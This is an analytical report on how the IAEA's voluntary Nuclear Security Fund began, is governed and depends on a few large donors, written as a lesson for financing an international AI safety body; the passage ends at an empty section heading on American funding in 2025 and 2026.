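# The IAEA Nuclear Security Fund and what it implies for financing an international AI safety body

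## Why the IAEA pays for nuclear security with voluntary money

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it for military purposes. Its 180 member states all sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year and approves the budget. A Board of Governors of 35 states recommends that budget and meets five times a year, and a Director General heads the staff, or Secretariat. The agency also helps states protect nuclear and radioactive material from theft and sabotage, work known as nuclear security. Since 2002, most of the money for this work has come from the Nuclear Security Fund, to which governments contribute voluntarily.

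In 2002 the IAEA's Board chose to pay for nuclear security with voluntary money, for reasons that had as much to do with the rest of the agency's budget as with security. Anyone who has to finance an international AI safety body will also have to decide whether to rely on voluntary money. Such a body would be an organisation of several states that assesses, monitors or reduces serious risks from advanced AI.

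### Security, safety and safeguards

Newcomers easily confuse three of the agency's tasks. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and protecting people from radiation. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material. Safeguards are the inspections and record checks the agency uses to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. A failed cooling pump is a safety matter, a guard who sells a door code is a security matter, and a government that hides plutonium from inspectors is a safeguards matter.

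The state's role also differs between safeguards and security, and this affects how each is funded. Safeguards inspectors check the state itself, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every party without nuclear weapons to let them in. In security the state is more like a client, because the agency helps only when a government asks. Responsibility for security inside a country "rests entirely with that State", according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025).

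The agency publishes guidance, the Nuclear Security Series, on topics such as guarding reactors and tracing lost material. It also sends teams of foreign experts to review countries' security arrangements. In the twelve months to June 2025 it completed five missions on physical protection, three on regulation and one on material outside official control. Over the same period it helped 13 countries, including Colombia and Yemen, to draft security laws and regulations. It trains guards, customs officers and regulators, partly at its own demonstration centre, and lends radiation detectors. It also runs the Incident and Trafficking Database, through which states share reports of smuggled, stolen and lost material. Much of this work responds to requests, so the programme's cost depends on how many arrive and how complicated they are, as the agency notes on its page *Resource Mobilization and the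 Nuclear Security Fund*.

### Three streams of money

The first stream is the regular budget. Every member owes a yearly assessed contribution (its dues), set by a scale that follows the United Nations' own. The United States pays the largest share, which was 25.3 percent in 2021 according to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021). The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, all but about €3 million of it from dues.

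Technical cooperation, the agency's aid to developing countries in fields such as cancer treatment, farming and water, has its own Technical Cooperation Fund. The agency sets each state a target contribution in proportion to its dues. Payment is voluntary, but the Secretariat takes account of who has paid when it allocates projects. The agency expects the fund and some additional gifts to provide €129.1 million for the technical cooperation programme in 2026.

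All other funding, including the Nuclear Security Fund, is extrabudgetary. Governments and other donors offer it outside the regular budget, often for purposes they choose. In its budget, the agency lists as "unfunded" the work it plans but cannot cover from dues, and then looks for donors. For 2026 this work comes to €187.6 million, which nobody has promised to provide.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lets readers compare nuclear security (Programme 3.5) with neighbouring programmes.

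| 2026, € million | Regular budget | Technical cooperation | Unfunded | Total | Regular budget's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | 7.3 | 0 | 43.0 | 50.3 | 15% |
| Safety of nuclear installations | 12.2 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 28.4 | 43% |
| Safeguards implementation | 151.1 | 0 | 44.7 | 195.8 | 77% |
| Whole agency | 442.1 | 129.1 | 187.6 | 758.9 | 58% |

For 2027 the regular budget again supplies €7.3 million for security, and the unfunded part falls slightly, to €41.9 million. In both years, then, the agency relies on donors for about 85 percent of the programme, a much larger share than for its other large programmes. Security takes less than 2 percent of the regular budget's operating money but accounts for 27 percent of all the operating costs for which the agency is seeking donors.

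### How the fund began

In September 2001, the month of the 11 September attacks, the IAEA's General Conference asked the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, for a thorough review of all the agency's work to prevent terrorism with nuclear or radioactive material. He reported to the Board in November, and the Board told him to go ahead with activities it had already approved wherever he had the means. The first pledges came that month, before there was a full plan for spending the money. The United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, each pledged $1.2 million, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *IAEA Action Plan to Guard Against Nuclear Terrorism* (2002).

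That plan went to the Board on 18 March 2002. It covered eight areas, including the physical protection of facilities, the detection of smuggling, the security of radioactive sources and the response to an attack. The IAEA (2002) put the cost at $12 million a year, plus another $20 million a year for urgent upgrades and equipment at nuclear facilities. On 19 March the Board approved the plan "in principle", on the understanding that extrabudgetary money would pay for it, and ElBaradei set up the fund to receive contributions.

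The first plan ran for two years, and the Board has continued to approve new ones. It approved the 2022–2025 plan in September 2021, and the Secretariat scheduled the 2026–2029 plan for the Board's September 2025 meeting. Approving a plan settles what the agency should do but does not oblige any member to pay for it.

### Why the Board chose voluntary contributions

*Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, by Mayhew and Kirsten, describes four options member states had in 2002 for funding nuclear security. They could contribute voluntarily to a fund, either with a suggested share for each state, much like the Technical Cooperation Fund, or without one. Or they could make compulsory contributions, either to a special fund with its own assessments or through the regular budget. They chose the least binding option, a voluntary fund with no suggested shares. Some members expected that predictable,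 assessed funding would eventually have to follow, but that view has never won consensus.

In *Nuclear Security*, an IAEA progress report from August 2002, ElBaradei wrote that the Board had agreed to voluntary funding because some measures were urgent and because there was a "range of views among Member States" about how to pay. Three arguments lie behind this range of views, and some are better supported by evidence than others.

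Developing countries left the clearest record of their position. At the Board's March meeting, the ambassador of the Philippines spoke for the Group of 77 and China, their caucus in UN bodies. The G-77 (2002) said that financing "should be voluntary and extra-budgetary" and must in no way affect the money for other programmes, especially technical cooperation. ElBaradei accepted this and promised in his August report that security would not advance at the expense of food, health and water projects, and that any security work done through technical cooperation would need additional funds.

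Choosing voluntary funding gave the group less protection than it wanted. In May the G-77 (2002) pointed out that activities paid for by donors would still "employ human and other resources included in the regular budget", since the agency's existing staff would have to run them. The group also had a low opinion of voluntary money in general. In another part of its March statement, on the budget for 2004–2005, it complained that the agency relied increasingly on extrabudgetary resources that were "neither predictable nor assured", and that the agency did not have the final say over how they were used. The developing countries knew about these defects but still asked for nuclear security, which they ranked below their own programmes, to be funded this way.

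Everyone accepted the second argument, that security is each state's own business. The G-77 said so in March, and ElBaradei told the same meeting that the new activities could not "diminish the primary responsibility of the State". But this is a weak reason for voluntary funding, because states are responsible for the safety of their reactors too, and dues cover 43 percent of the agency's work on the safety of installations. ElBaradei himself argued, in the IAEA's *Excerpts from the Introductory Statement*, that the plan would benefit every state, with or without a nuclear programme, and that this should encourage all of them to contribute. That supports sharing the cost widely. It also means that a state can benefit while leaving others to pay, which is the usual reason for making payment compulsory.

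The third argument concerns the major contributors' policy on budgets, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Since the 1960s the largest Western contributors to the UN system have consulted on costs through the Geneva Group. John Carlson and John Tilemann, who was chief of staff to two IAEA Directors General, discussed the group's influence in a September 2026 Korea Times article, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. They write that in the 1980s the group began to impose "zero real growth", which lets budgets rise only with inflation. This later hardened into "zero nominal growth", under which budgets do not rise at all and so lose purchasing power. Governments that held to this policy would still pay extra, outside the regular budget, for programmes they thought vital.

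Nuclear security after 2001 fits that pattern closely. The ceiling certainly applied at the time, since the G-77 referred in its March statement to the zero-real-growth criterion as a fixed condition of the coming budget. But the evidence does not include a 2002 statement from a major payer that this was why security should stay out of the regular budget. It is still reasonable to treat the policy as a cause that worked by making the other options harder to adopt.

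In May 2002 the G-77 counted $32.9 million of core work for 2003 that the regular budget did not cover, and put this at more than 10 percent of that budget. The regular budget was therefore below $329 million, and a security plan of $12 million a year would have taken over 3.6 percent of it. Because the budget was capped, that money would have had to come from another programme. Rich countries refused to raise dues, which kept the cap in place, and developing countries therefore feared cuts to technical cooperation. A voluntary fund satisfied both groups because it required neither higher dues nor such cuts. If the cap had been negotiable, the G-77 would have had less reason to object to funding security from the regular budget, though its members also pay dues and had their own interest in keeping them low.

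### What the choice gained in speed

Supporters of voluntary funding could claim speed as its main advantage. "We moved rapidly to respond," ElBaradei said in an IAEA news item of September 2002. The regular budget needs a two-thirds majority in both the Board and the General Conference, which normally votes in September on the following year's budget. Even if members had agreed to higher dues at the first attempt, the increase could hardly have brought in any money before 2003. By 2 August 2002, the fund had pledges of $7.7 million and had received $3.4 million.

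These sums paid for a start but fell well short of the plan. Pledges covered 64 percent of one year's cost, and cash in hand covered 28 percent. The activities listed in the August report include advisory missions to Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Romania, and workshops in six countries on defining the kind of attacker that a facility must be able to stop. But the list starts in September 2001, so it includes some work from before the fund existed. In January 2002, for example, the agency was already helping Georgia recover two large abandoned radioactive sources. Other work had stalled, according to the same report. The agency had no money for the security of material in transport, apart from one planned meeting of consultants, and the expansion of the trafficking database had to wait. Willing states did act within months, which is consistent with the argument for voluntary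 funding, but their money covered only part of the plan.

### Attempts to move security into the regular budget

The Board's decision came with a promise to review the funding mechanism in one to two years. The best-documented attempt to change it came in 2009, when the Secretariat proposed in its draft budget for 2010–2011 to bring nuclear security activities into the regular budget. The agency's External Auditor, Norbert Hauser, argued in his report on the 2008 accounts that the threat of nuclear terrorism warranted predictable and assured resources from the regular budget. He also recommended giving each member an indicative share of extrabudgetary contributions, an arrangement close to an option that members had passed over in 2002.

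Developing countries opposed both ideas. The G-77's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2009), which Argentina's ambassador delivered that April, rests mainly on the agency's founding Statute. The group argued that voluntary funding was justified because nuclear security "is NOT a statutory function of the Agency". This argument has some basis in the text, since Article II of the Statute covers spreading the benefits of atomic energy and ensuring that the agency's assistance does not further any military purpose, but does not mention theft or sabotage.

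However, the agency does not follow this argument when deciding who pays. Technical cooperation, which the G-77 called the main statutory function, also runs on voluntary money. This was the group's main complaint. It called the proposal "discriminatory" because the Secretariat wanted to make funding more certain for security but not for technical cooperation. The group added that indicative shares would make every member pay for "the priorities of a few". So the quarrel was largely over which programme should get assured money first. An agreement to move both onto dues together might have met the objection, but it would have required a large rise in dues, which the Geneva Group's policy existed to prevent.

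The attempt had limited success. According to the Congressional Research Service, the regular budget has covered a small part of the security programme's operating costs since 2009, and donors have continued to cover most of them. In May 2010 the G-77 repeated that security was not a core statutory function and that this justified voluntary funding (G-77, 2010). In *Nuclear Security* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, still found the programme heavily dependent on voluntary contributions and listed the stability of the programme's funding among the things the IAEA could improve.

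Pressure on the regular budget has meanwhile grown. Because of high inflation in 2022, the Secretariat needed an 11.6 percent increase for 2023 to keep the budget level in real terms. Members approved 6.6 percent, according to Mayhew and Kirsten. For 2026–2027 the Secretariat again asked for zero real growth, which by the agency's price formula meant 3.8 percent more in each year, but members agreed on zero nominal growth. The security programme's share of the regular budget therefore stands at €7,329,108 in both years, one euro more than in 2025. By 2027 that will be about 7 percent less than the formula would have given it. By September 2026 the two largest payers, the United States and China, were also late in paying their existing dues.

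## How a pledge becomes a finished activity

Before the Nuclear Security Fund can pay for anything, a recipient government has to ask for help, the Board has to approve a plan, and a donor has to agree on terms with the Secretariat. Each of them can slow the process. The donor has the most influence when it sets the conditions of its gift.

### From a request to a list of unfunded work

A government that wants help usually draws up an Integrated Nuclear Security Sustainability Plan with the agency, which records the country's weaknesses and its priorities for fixing them. Some of the findings come from the agency's advisory missions, and since June 2025 officials have also been able to fill in a self-assessment online. The recipient government decides whether to accept the finished plan, so work can stall at the start. At the end of 2024, 93 states had approved plans and another 17 plans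 were awaiting acceptance, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025).

The Secretariat turns these needs into two documents. Staff draft the four-year Nuclear Security Plan after meetings with member states, the Board approves it, and the General Conference takes note of it. The two-year programme and budget then divides the work into 13 projects and shows how much of each the dues will cover. For 2026, all 13 have an unfunded part, from €0.55 million for coordinating guidance to €5.9 million for education and training. At this stage, donor governments on the Board have the same vote on the plan as other members.

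A donor can learn little from the IAEA's budget about what a contribution to nuclear security would fund. For most safety projects, the IAEA lists the tasks that need funding, such as missions to review reactor sites. For every security project, it gives the same phrase, "support to the implementation of the Nuclear Security Plan". According to the IAEA's *How to Contribute*, governments considering a pledge can ask the Secretariat for a separate list of projects that contains the details.

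### The pledge and its conditions

The IAEA encourages donors to consult its Secretariat before pledging. In practice, they deal with one of the four sections in the Division of Nuclear Security. That section manages the fund and reports to donors, according to the IAEA job notice *Programme Officer (NSNS)(P3)*. The donor then sends a pledge letter, which must state that the contribution is for the fund, who is making it, and its amount or nature. The agency replies and begins a formal acceptance process. It vets companies and other non-governmental donors before accepting their contributions.

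The IAEA does not ask for a payment date in these instructions, and a pledge can remain unpaid for some time. At the end of 2024, the agency as a whole was still waiting for €18.1 million in voluntary contributions, according to *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025).

Donors can demand a lot in return for their money. Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry, summarizes one of its agreements with the fund in *Protecting nuclear materials and facilities and deterring cyberattacks*. Canada gives C$4.65 million between March 2026 and July 2028 for three activities. One is a series of at least six meetings to produce guidance on the security of small modular reactors, and the others are international conferences on transport and on computer security. The summary also lists the results Canada expects, such as greater awareness of threats to nuclear facilities'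 computers.

The IAEA took a risk on the computer security conference, because it had to fix a date and assign staff long before it had Canada's money. The conference was due in May 2026, two months after this agreement began, and its programme committee had already met twice by June 2025.

Donors can also use the fund for purposes beyond nuclear security. In 2022 Canada gave it C$5 million for work in Ukraine that covers safety and safeguards as well as security, and includes protective equipment for the agency's inspection staff. The grant runs until the end of 2026, and Canada recorded an amendment to it in March of that year, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Strengthening nuclear security, safety and safeguards in Ukraine*.

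The European Union also asks for public credit. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1656* (2020) names the areas that EU governments' money should support and requires the agency to make the EU's role visible. It also requires "proactive and innovative public outreach activities" for every part of the project, with resources set aside for them.

Conditions like these can leave money unspent while planned work waits. Only about a tenth of contributions in 2024 were not tied to specific activities. In January 2025 the IAEA had a list of activities, already presented to donors, that it could not fund from existing gifts because of the donors' conditions. In March 2026 the EU complained to the Board of a "significant funding shortfall" in some parts of the programme and called on other donors to give more (*EU Statement on Agenda item 3*, 2026). The EU's own latest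 gift, of €7.2 million, is for training and other capacity building, support to Ukraine and a fellowship programme. More money with similar ties would close the gaps only if donors happened to choose the underfunded work.

### Spending the money and reporting on it

Once money is available for a project, the Secretariat sets aside a sum called the allotment, which can combine awards from several donors. Accounting rules sometimes prevent the agency from counting a gift as revenue until it has finished the work and reported on it, which may be in a later year. The allotment and revenue figures for the same year may therefore cover different gifts.

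The agency runs the activity, but can do so only if people can meet and governments send them. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped most courses and missions, its spending equaled only 16 percent of that year's allotment.

The IAEA keeps donors informed through regular coordination meetings, individual reports and dashboards that show each donor how its contributions are being used. It shared dashboards with 17 donors in 2024, when 38 contributed. To gather evidence of results, it also surveyed about 2,800 participants six months after training events on whether they had used what they learned. Among those trained in detecting radioactive material, 67 percent of respondents said they had made significant improvements at work. These answers are self-reported and cannot show whether the training made smugglers more likely to be caught.

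All this reporting takes staff time. Contributions have ranged from a few thousand euros to more than €11 million, according to the IAEA's *Contributions*. A small gift with its own conditions and report may need nearly as much administration as a large one. International organisations commonly take a percentage of each gift to cover administration, accounting, recruitment and office space. The agency states no rate in its instructions to donors.

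The IAEA's budget offers some indirect evidence of who bears these costs. For 2026, dues supply €2.64 million for "corporate shared services" across the nuclear safety and security programme, and the agency seeks only about €63,000 for them from donors, even though it is looking to donors for 59 percent of the programme's money. This fits the G-77's warning in 2002 that donors' projects would draw on resources that everyone pays for. However, the agency may recover some overheads through the price of individual projects, in which case the subsidy from dues would be smaller than these figures suggest.

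### Gifts in kind and joint funding

Some donors give equipment, expertise or a place to hold a course. The agency's accounts for 2024 include €10.2 million of contributions in kind for all its programmes, but €7.5 million of that was Austria's provision of the Vienna headquarters. The remaining €2.7 million is certainly less than what governments provide. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013), an American research institute, pointed out that some governments lend laboratories and staff whose costs never appear on the balance sheet, and concluded that nobody can know exactly how much outside help each programme receives.

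Governments also lend specialists, known as cost-free experts because the agency does not pay them. Donors fund some posts on the agency's own staff as well. The IAEA cited growth in these posts as one of the main reasons its spending on salaries and benefits rose by €50.5 million in 2024. Both arrangements bring in skills the regular budget could not afford. But they also make jobs depend on donations that may end, and a lent expert can go home with knowledge the agency still needs.

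In 2024 the agency paid for 49 percent of its nuclear security events with money from more than one source, up from 31 percent in 2023. Joint funding lets an event go ahead even if no single donor would pay for all of it, and losing one contributor doesn't necessarily cancel it. But the agency has to satisfy several sets of conditions at once.

### The training centre at Seibersdorf

The agency's largest recent success in raising money for nuclear security was for the Nuclear Security Training and Demonstration Centre, at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, 30 kilometres south of Vienna. The centre has more than 2,000 square metres of equipment and simulated sites, where trainees practise protecting a facility, detecting smuggled material or examining a radioactive crime scene.

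The project began when governments asked for more training, as new countries took up nuclear power and after a stronger version of the main treaty on protecting nuclear material came into force in 2016. The agency compared their needs with what national training centres could offer and designed its own centre to fill the gaps.

The first pledges came to more than €11.3 million. Saudi Arabia promised €8.3 million, the United Kingdom €2 million and the United States €1 million, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Construction started in July 2021, with opening planned for 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Work starts on IAEA nuclear security training facility* (2021). The agency inaugurated the centre on schedule, on 3 October 2023. By then 15 donors had provided over €18 million, plus gifts in kind, according to the IAEA (2023). Saudi Arabia's pledge accounted for nearly half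 of that sum, which paid for the whole multi-purpose building that includes the centre.

By September 2024 the centre had 17 donors, counting both money and in-kind gifts. The IAEA's *Donors* lists the European Union and 16 states, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The list gives no amounts or dates, so it does not show how much Russia gave or whether it gave before invading Ukraine in 2022. But Russia also contributed to the fund in 2023, so the war had not ended its support by then.

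Rivals probably found the project easy to support together because the centre trains people from any country and does no inspections. The project also had a clear price and end date, and it gave donors something to show for their money. Saudi Arabia's ambassador broke ground with the Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Arab News ran the headline *Saudi Arabia donates nearly $10m for ground breaking IAEA nuclear terrorism training*.

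Donors outside government, which the IAEA does not name in its review, also pledged specialised equipment for the centre. Until recently, companies and other private organisations had given to the fund mostly in connection with exhibition space at the agency's conferences. Donated equipment saves money, but it is worth vetting because a manufacturer also promotes its products when its detectors are used to train customs officers from many countries.

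In 2024 the centre hosted 50 events with over 700 participants and experts, and by the end of the year it offered 28 courses and workshops, up from 23 at its opening. The agency's spending on training rose by €3.2 million that year, which it said was mainly due to the growing number of events at Seibersdorf.

Funding for them is less settled than funding for the building was. In September 2024 the agency was still raising money to operate the centre. In July 2025, almost two years after the opening, the IAEA reported that it "continues to consider" the centre's long-term sustainability, including its finances. The 2026–2027 budget has no separate line for the centre. The closest project, education and training, receives €0.36 million from dues in 2026, about 6 percent of its planned cost. Some of the centre's courses probably fall under other projects, such as computer security, so its full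 running cost could be higher or lower than that project's total. Either way, most of the money has to come from donors.

Five of the 17 donors that paid for the Seibersdorf centre's building gave nothing to the fund in 2024: Armenia, Brazil, Denmark, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia, which made by far the largest of the first pledges, gave nothing in 2023 either. None of them broke a promise, because donors who pay for construction have no duty to pay for instructors and repairs afterwards. The centre hosted 34 of the agency's 58 international training events on nuclear security in 2024 and more than half of them in 2025, so a shortage of operating money would now disrupt most of that training. The founders of an AI safety body would face the same problem if they raised money for a shared testing laboratory without agreeing who would pay to run it.

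## Measuring how far the fund depends on a few donors

The fund can survive the loss of a donor like Saudi Arabia if enough others give comparable sums, but in its early years it could hardly have survived the loss of the United States, which had promised two thirds of the money. The evidence for this is an IAEA table of every pledge made up to 31 July 2003. The table is old, but it gives an amount for each donor, so anyone can calculate how much the fund depended on each one.

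### Donors' shares in 2003

By that date 21 governments and the Nuclear Threat Initiative had pledged $22.93 million, about three times the total of a year earlier.

| Donor | Pledge, $ thousand | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15,401 | 67.2% | 0.4511 |
| Canada | 3,066 | 13.4% | 0.0179 |
| United Kingdom | 1,182 | 5.2% | 0.0027 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | 1,150 | 5.0% | 0.0025 |
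| Netherlands | 511 | 2.2% | 0.0005 |
| Japan | 500 | 2.2% | 0.0005 |
| France | 460 | 2.0% | 0.0004 |
| 15 others together | 661 | 2.9% | 0.0001 |
| All donors | 22,931 | 100% | 0.476 |

The simplest measure is the largest donor's share of income, which is what the fund would lose if that donor left. A second is the combined share of the few largest donors. Here four donors account for 91 percent, and the other 18 for 9 percent.

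Unlike these two measures, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to study competition between firms, takes account of every donor. It is the sum of the squares of the donors' shares. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. In 2003 the American share alone contributed 0.451 of the total of 0.476. If *n* donors all give the same amount, the index is 1/*n*, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. For 22 equal donors the index would be 0.045, whereas the actual figure of 0.476 corresponds to 2.1 equal donors.

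The index should be read together with the total. If the United States had withdrawn in August 2003, Canada would have become the largest donor, with 41 percent of what was left, and the index would have fallen to 0.23, equivalent to 4.4 equal donors. The fund would have looked half as concentrated by this measure, despite losing two thirds of its money.

The index also treats donors as independent, which they may not be. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is private but American, and counting it with the United States raises the American share to 72 percent.

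The agency had received only $13.3 million, or 58 percent of the pledges, and the table did not show who had paid. The United States could have supplied anywhere from 43 percent of that money, if every other donor had paid in full, to all of it, if no other donor had paid anything. The index is therefore based on what donors promised and may not reflect what the agency had received.

Eleven governments had given services, equipment or the use of facilities, and six of them, including China, Germany and India, had pledged no cash. Since nobody put a monetary value on these contributions, the cash figures probably make the fund look somewhat more dependent on the United States than it was.

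### Why the number of donors misleads

The IAEA usually reports how many donors it has. It reported 38 for 2024, up from 35 for 2023. But 16 of the 38 were non-governmental, and most non-governmental donors have paid only small sums for exhibition space.

Small donors barely change the index. If the 2003 table included 16 more companies that each pledged $5,000, the number of donors would rise from 22 to 38, but the number of equal donors implied by the index would rise only from 2.10 to 2.12.

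Governments are the better group to count. Twenty-one states and the European Union gave in 2024, compared with 16 states and the EU in 2023, so the increase among governments was larger than the headline figure suggests. Some of the increase may be due to the timing of payments. Canada, the second-largest donor in 2003, was missing from the 2023 list but back on it in 2024. A government that pays for several years' work at once will appear on some annual lists and not others, even if its policy hasn't changed.

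The donor base has hardly widened over the longer term. The 2003 table lists 21 states, and 21 states gave in 2024, about one in nine of the agency's members. Eleven states are on both lists. Those that dropped out include Norway, Austria and the Czech Republic, and the newer donors include China, Germany and Pakistan. Altogether 48 states have given since the fund began, but only 25 of them gave between 2020 and 2024.

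Ten of the 21 states that gave in 2024 belong to the EU, so they also help pay for the EU's own contribution. Pressure on European budgets could affect half of the fund's official donors at once.

### What outsiders can establish about recent years

The IAEA's recent public reports name the fund's donors but do not give the amount each paid. Its accounts show some amounts by donor, but these cover voluntary contributions to the whole agency. Without amounts for the fund itself, nobody outside the agency and its members can calculate the index for 2024 or tell whether the American share has risen or fallen since 2003.

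American budget documents do not show how much the United States gives to the fund. Congress provided $94.8 million a year in voluntary money for the IAEA from fiscal year 2017 to 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, which gives no separate figure for the fund. Most of the money went to technical cooperation. Another large part went to the Peaceful Uses Initiative, which pays for projects such as diagnostic equipment for disease outbreaks. The United States promised the initiative $50 million over five years on three occasions. The American contribution to nuclear security must therefore be much smaller than $94.8 million a year, but it cannot be calculated by subtraction because the remainder also covers other work.

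At the end of 2024, the IAEA reported holding €28.0 million in voluntary contributions that donors had paid in advance for programmes other than technical cooperation. The United States had provided €23.1 million of this, or 83 percent. The agency held another €61.8 million that it could not yet count as revenue because it had not yet met the donors' conditions, and 32 percent of that came from the European Commission. These balances suggest that the agency's voluntary income still depends heavily on two donors. They cannot be converted into shares of the Nuclear Security Fund, since they include money for safeguards and other work. They also depend on timing, because a donor that pays early and whose projects run slowly will look larger than it is.

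The European Union told the Board in March 2026 that it had given nearly €67 million to the agency's nuclear security work since 2003, or about €3 million a year. The fund's allotments averaged €40 million a year from 2019 to 2024, so if the EU gave at its average rate in those years, it supplied roughly 7 percent.

The EU's share of any single year's contributions depends on how its gift is counted. The latest gift, €7.2 million, covers 2024 to 2027. The IAEA's figures for flexible contributions imply that all contributions in 2024 came to about €43 million. The EU's share of that total is 17 percent if the whole gift is counted in 2024, but 4 percent if it is spread evenly over the four years. The same problem affects every donor that signs multi-year agreements, so a one-year table can mislead even when it is complete.

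For the other large donors, the only evidence is individual gifts. The largest of those already described is Saudi Arabia's €8.3 million for the Seibersdorf centre, yet the country is not among the 26 donors that the IAEA lists for 2020 to 2024. It must have paid before 2020 or through another channel. Canada's gifts are easier to trace because the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists each agreement separately, with the fund as the recipient and the Canadian programme that pays. If every donor kept a register like this, outsiders could rebuild the 2003 table for any year, but it would be simpler for the agency to publish the table again.

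Publishing how much each country gives would also help donors. A finance ministry considering a gift cannot tell from the public lists whether countries of similar wealth give far more or far less than it does, so it has little reason to feel embarrassed by a small contribution.

### Why large states pay and most others do not

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why large members tend to carry the cost of shared goods. The paper is about NATO, but its argument applies to anything that benefits every member, including those that don't pay. Each state compares the cost of giving a little more with the benefit to itself, and ignores the benefit to everyone else.

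Suppose two states benefit from a fund of *G* million euros. The large state values it at 10 ln *G* million and the small one at 3 ln *G* million, where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as *G* grows. One more million is then worth about 10/*G* million to the large state and 3/*G* million to the small one. If each state decides alone, the large state gives until another million is worth exactly what it costs, at *G* = 10. At that point another million is worth only €300,000 to the small state, so the small state gives nothing and the large state pays for the whole fund. Both would be better off with a fund of €13 million and a fair division of the cost, because at that size the two states' combined benefit from another million equals its cost.

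In the fuller version of the theory, small members may give something, but less than in proportion to their income. The paper found this pattern in NATO, where members with larger economies spent a larger share of their income on defence in 1964.

The IAEA's scale of dues follows members' capacity to pay, so comparing shares of pledges with shares of dues gives a rough test of the theory. The United States made 67 percent of the pledges in 2003 and owed 25.3 percent of the dues in 2021. Most members pledged nothing. Both findings fit the theory.

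The other donors' pledges did not closely match their shares of the dues. Canada owed 2.6 percent of the dues but made 13.4 percent of the pledges, about five times its share. Japan owed 8.2 percent and pledged 2.2 percent, while Germany owed 5.9 percent and pledged no cash. The comparison is imperfect because the dues and pledges are from different years, but Japan's share of the dues was higher in 2003 than in 2021, so using the 2003 scale would make its pledge look even smaller relative to its dues.

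The theory is about how much each government values the good, and size is only a proxy for that. Canada evidently valued nuclear security more than its size would suggest, or got something else for its money. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for the second possibility, since a member will give more if its spending also brings benefits that others do not share. Donors to the fund can choose the activity they support and take public credit for it.

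Private benefits probably explain the smallest gifts too. Bulgaria and Romania, which both had advisory missions from the agency in its first year of new security work, pledged $15,000 and $27,550, and Iran and Israel pledged $30,000 each, whereas the small state in the example above gives nothing. These sums were too small to noticeably improve anyone's security, so the governments presumably gave to show goodwill or to be seen to take part.

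Governments have also used public events to encourage each other to contribute. The United States started a series of Nuclear Security Summits, at which about 50 national leaders made commitments between 2010 and 2016. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits summit pledges with consistent increases in the agency's funding for nuclear security. At an IAEA conference in February 2020, ministers and officials announced another $20 million for the fund. But some of the states left out of the summits resented them and did not want the agency to carry on the work of what they saw as an exclusive club, according to interviews the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) held for its 2019 audit. Although the summits raised more money from the states that attended, they may have made it harder to get contributions from others.

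The theory's other prediction, that the fund will be too small, is harder to test. The agency reports large amounts of unfunded work, but it drew up the list itself and may have included more than is needed. The fund is also not the only way to pay for nuclear security. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* lists $2.37 billion for the US agency's nonproliferation work in fiscal year 2026. This is roughly 40 times what the IAEA plans to spend on its whole security programme, although it covers more than security. The United States could therefore account for a larger share of the worldwide effort than of the fund. It can also take its money elsewhere if it dislikes how the IAEA works, which few other donors can do on that scale.

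Dues are also concentrated, but much less so. On the 2021 scale the index is about 0.10, the same as for ten equal payers, compared with two for the fund in 2003. The United States supplied just over 34 percent of the 2004 budget for safeguards, which rely mainly on dues, counting both dues and voluntary cash, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005). Dues have become more concentrated since 2021. The United States and China together owed 37 percent that year and now owe 45 percent, according to The Korea Times.

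### Whether large donors steer the agency

If two or three governments supply most of the money, they may also decide what the agency does. The G-77 feared this in 2009. Ten years later, IAEA officials gave the concern some support when they told GAO auditors that they planned their work around the conditions attached to donations instead of the programme's overall needs. They added that donors could fund posts for their own experts, whether or not the division needed them.

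The usual reply to concerns about donor influence is that member states approve the plan. Only the Board votes on it, but the IAEA says the Secretariat first discusses it with other member states, individually and in groups. The committee that approves the agency's security guidance is also open to every member.

This reply answers only part of the objection. By approving a plan, members control what the agency may do, but not what it does first. GAO found no guidelines in the agency's planning documents for ranking activities, and officials told the auditors that they dealt with requests as they came in and as resources allowed. When every project in an approved plan is short of money and none has priority, donors decide which go first. A large donor can therefore determine which approved work happens this year, though it probably cannot push the agency into work that the Board has rejected.

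Even so, donors' control has limits. About three officials from foreign missions complained to GAO that the division's accounting was opaque and that donors struggled to tell how it had used their contributions. Donors firmly in control would not have had this problem. The agency has since introduced its donor dashboards, which may have reduced it.

An outsider cannot tell from spending totals alone whether donors or recipients set the fund's priorities. In 2024 the fund's spending on writing guidance more than doubled, and spending on education and training rose by over 60 percent. The IAEA attributes the growth to priorities that member states identified in their sustainability plans, but donors' preferences could have produced the same increases. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how much each donor gave to each project and compare this with what recipients had asked for.

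Some of the states most worried about donors' influence have helped to increase it. American and other officials told GAO that members who oppose a larger security role for the agency also resist paying for it through the regular budget. Their resistance may keep the programme smaller, but it leaves more of it dependent on donors.

### American money in 2025 and 2026

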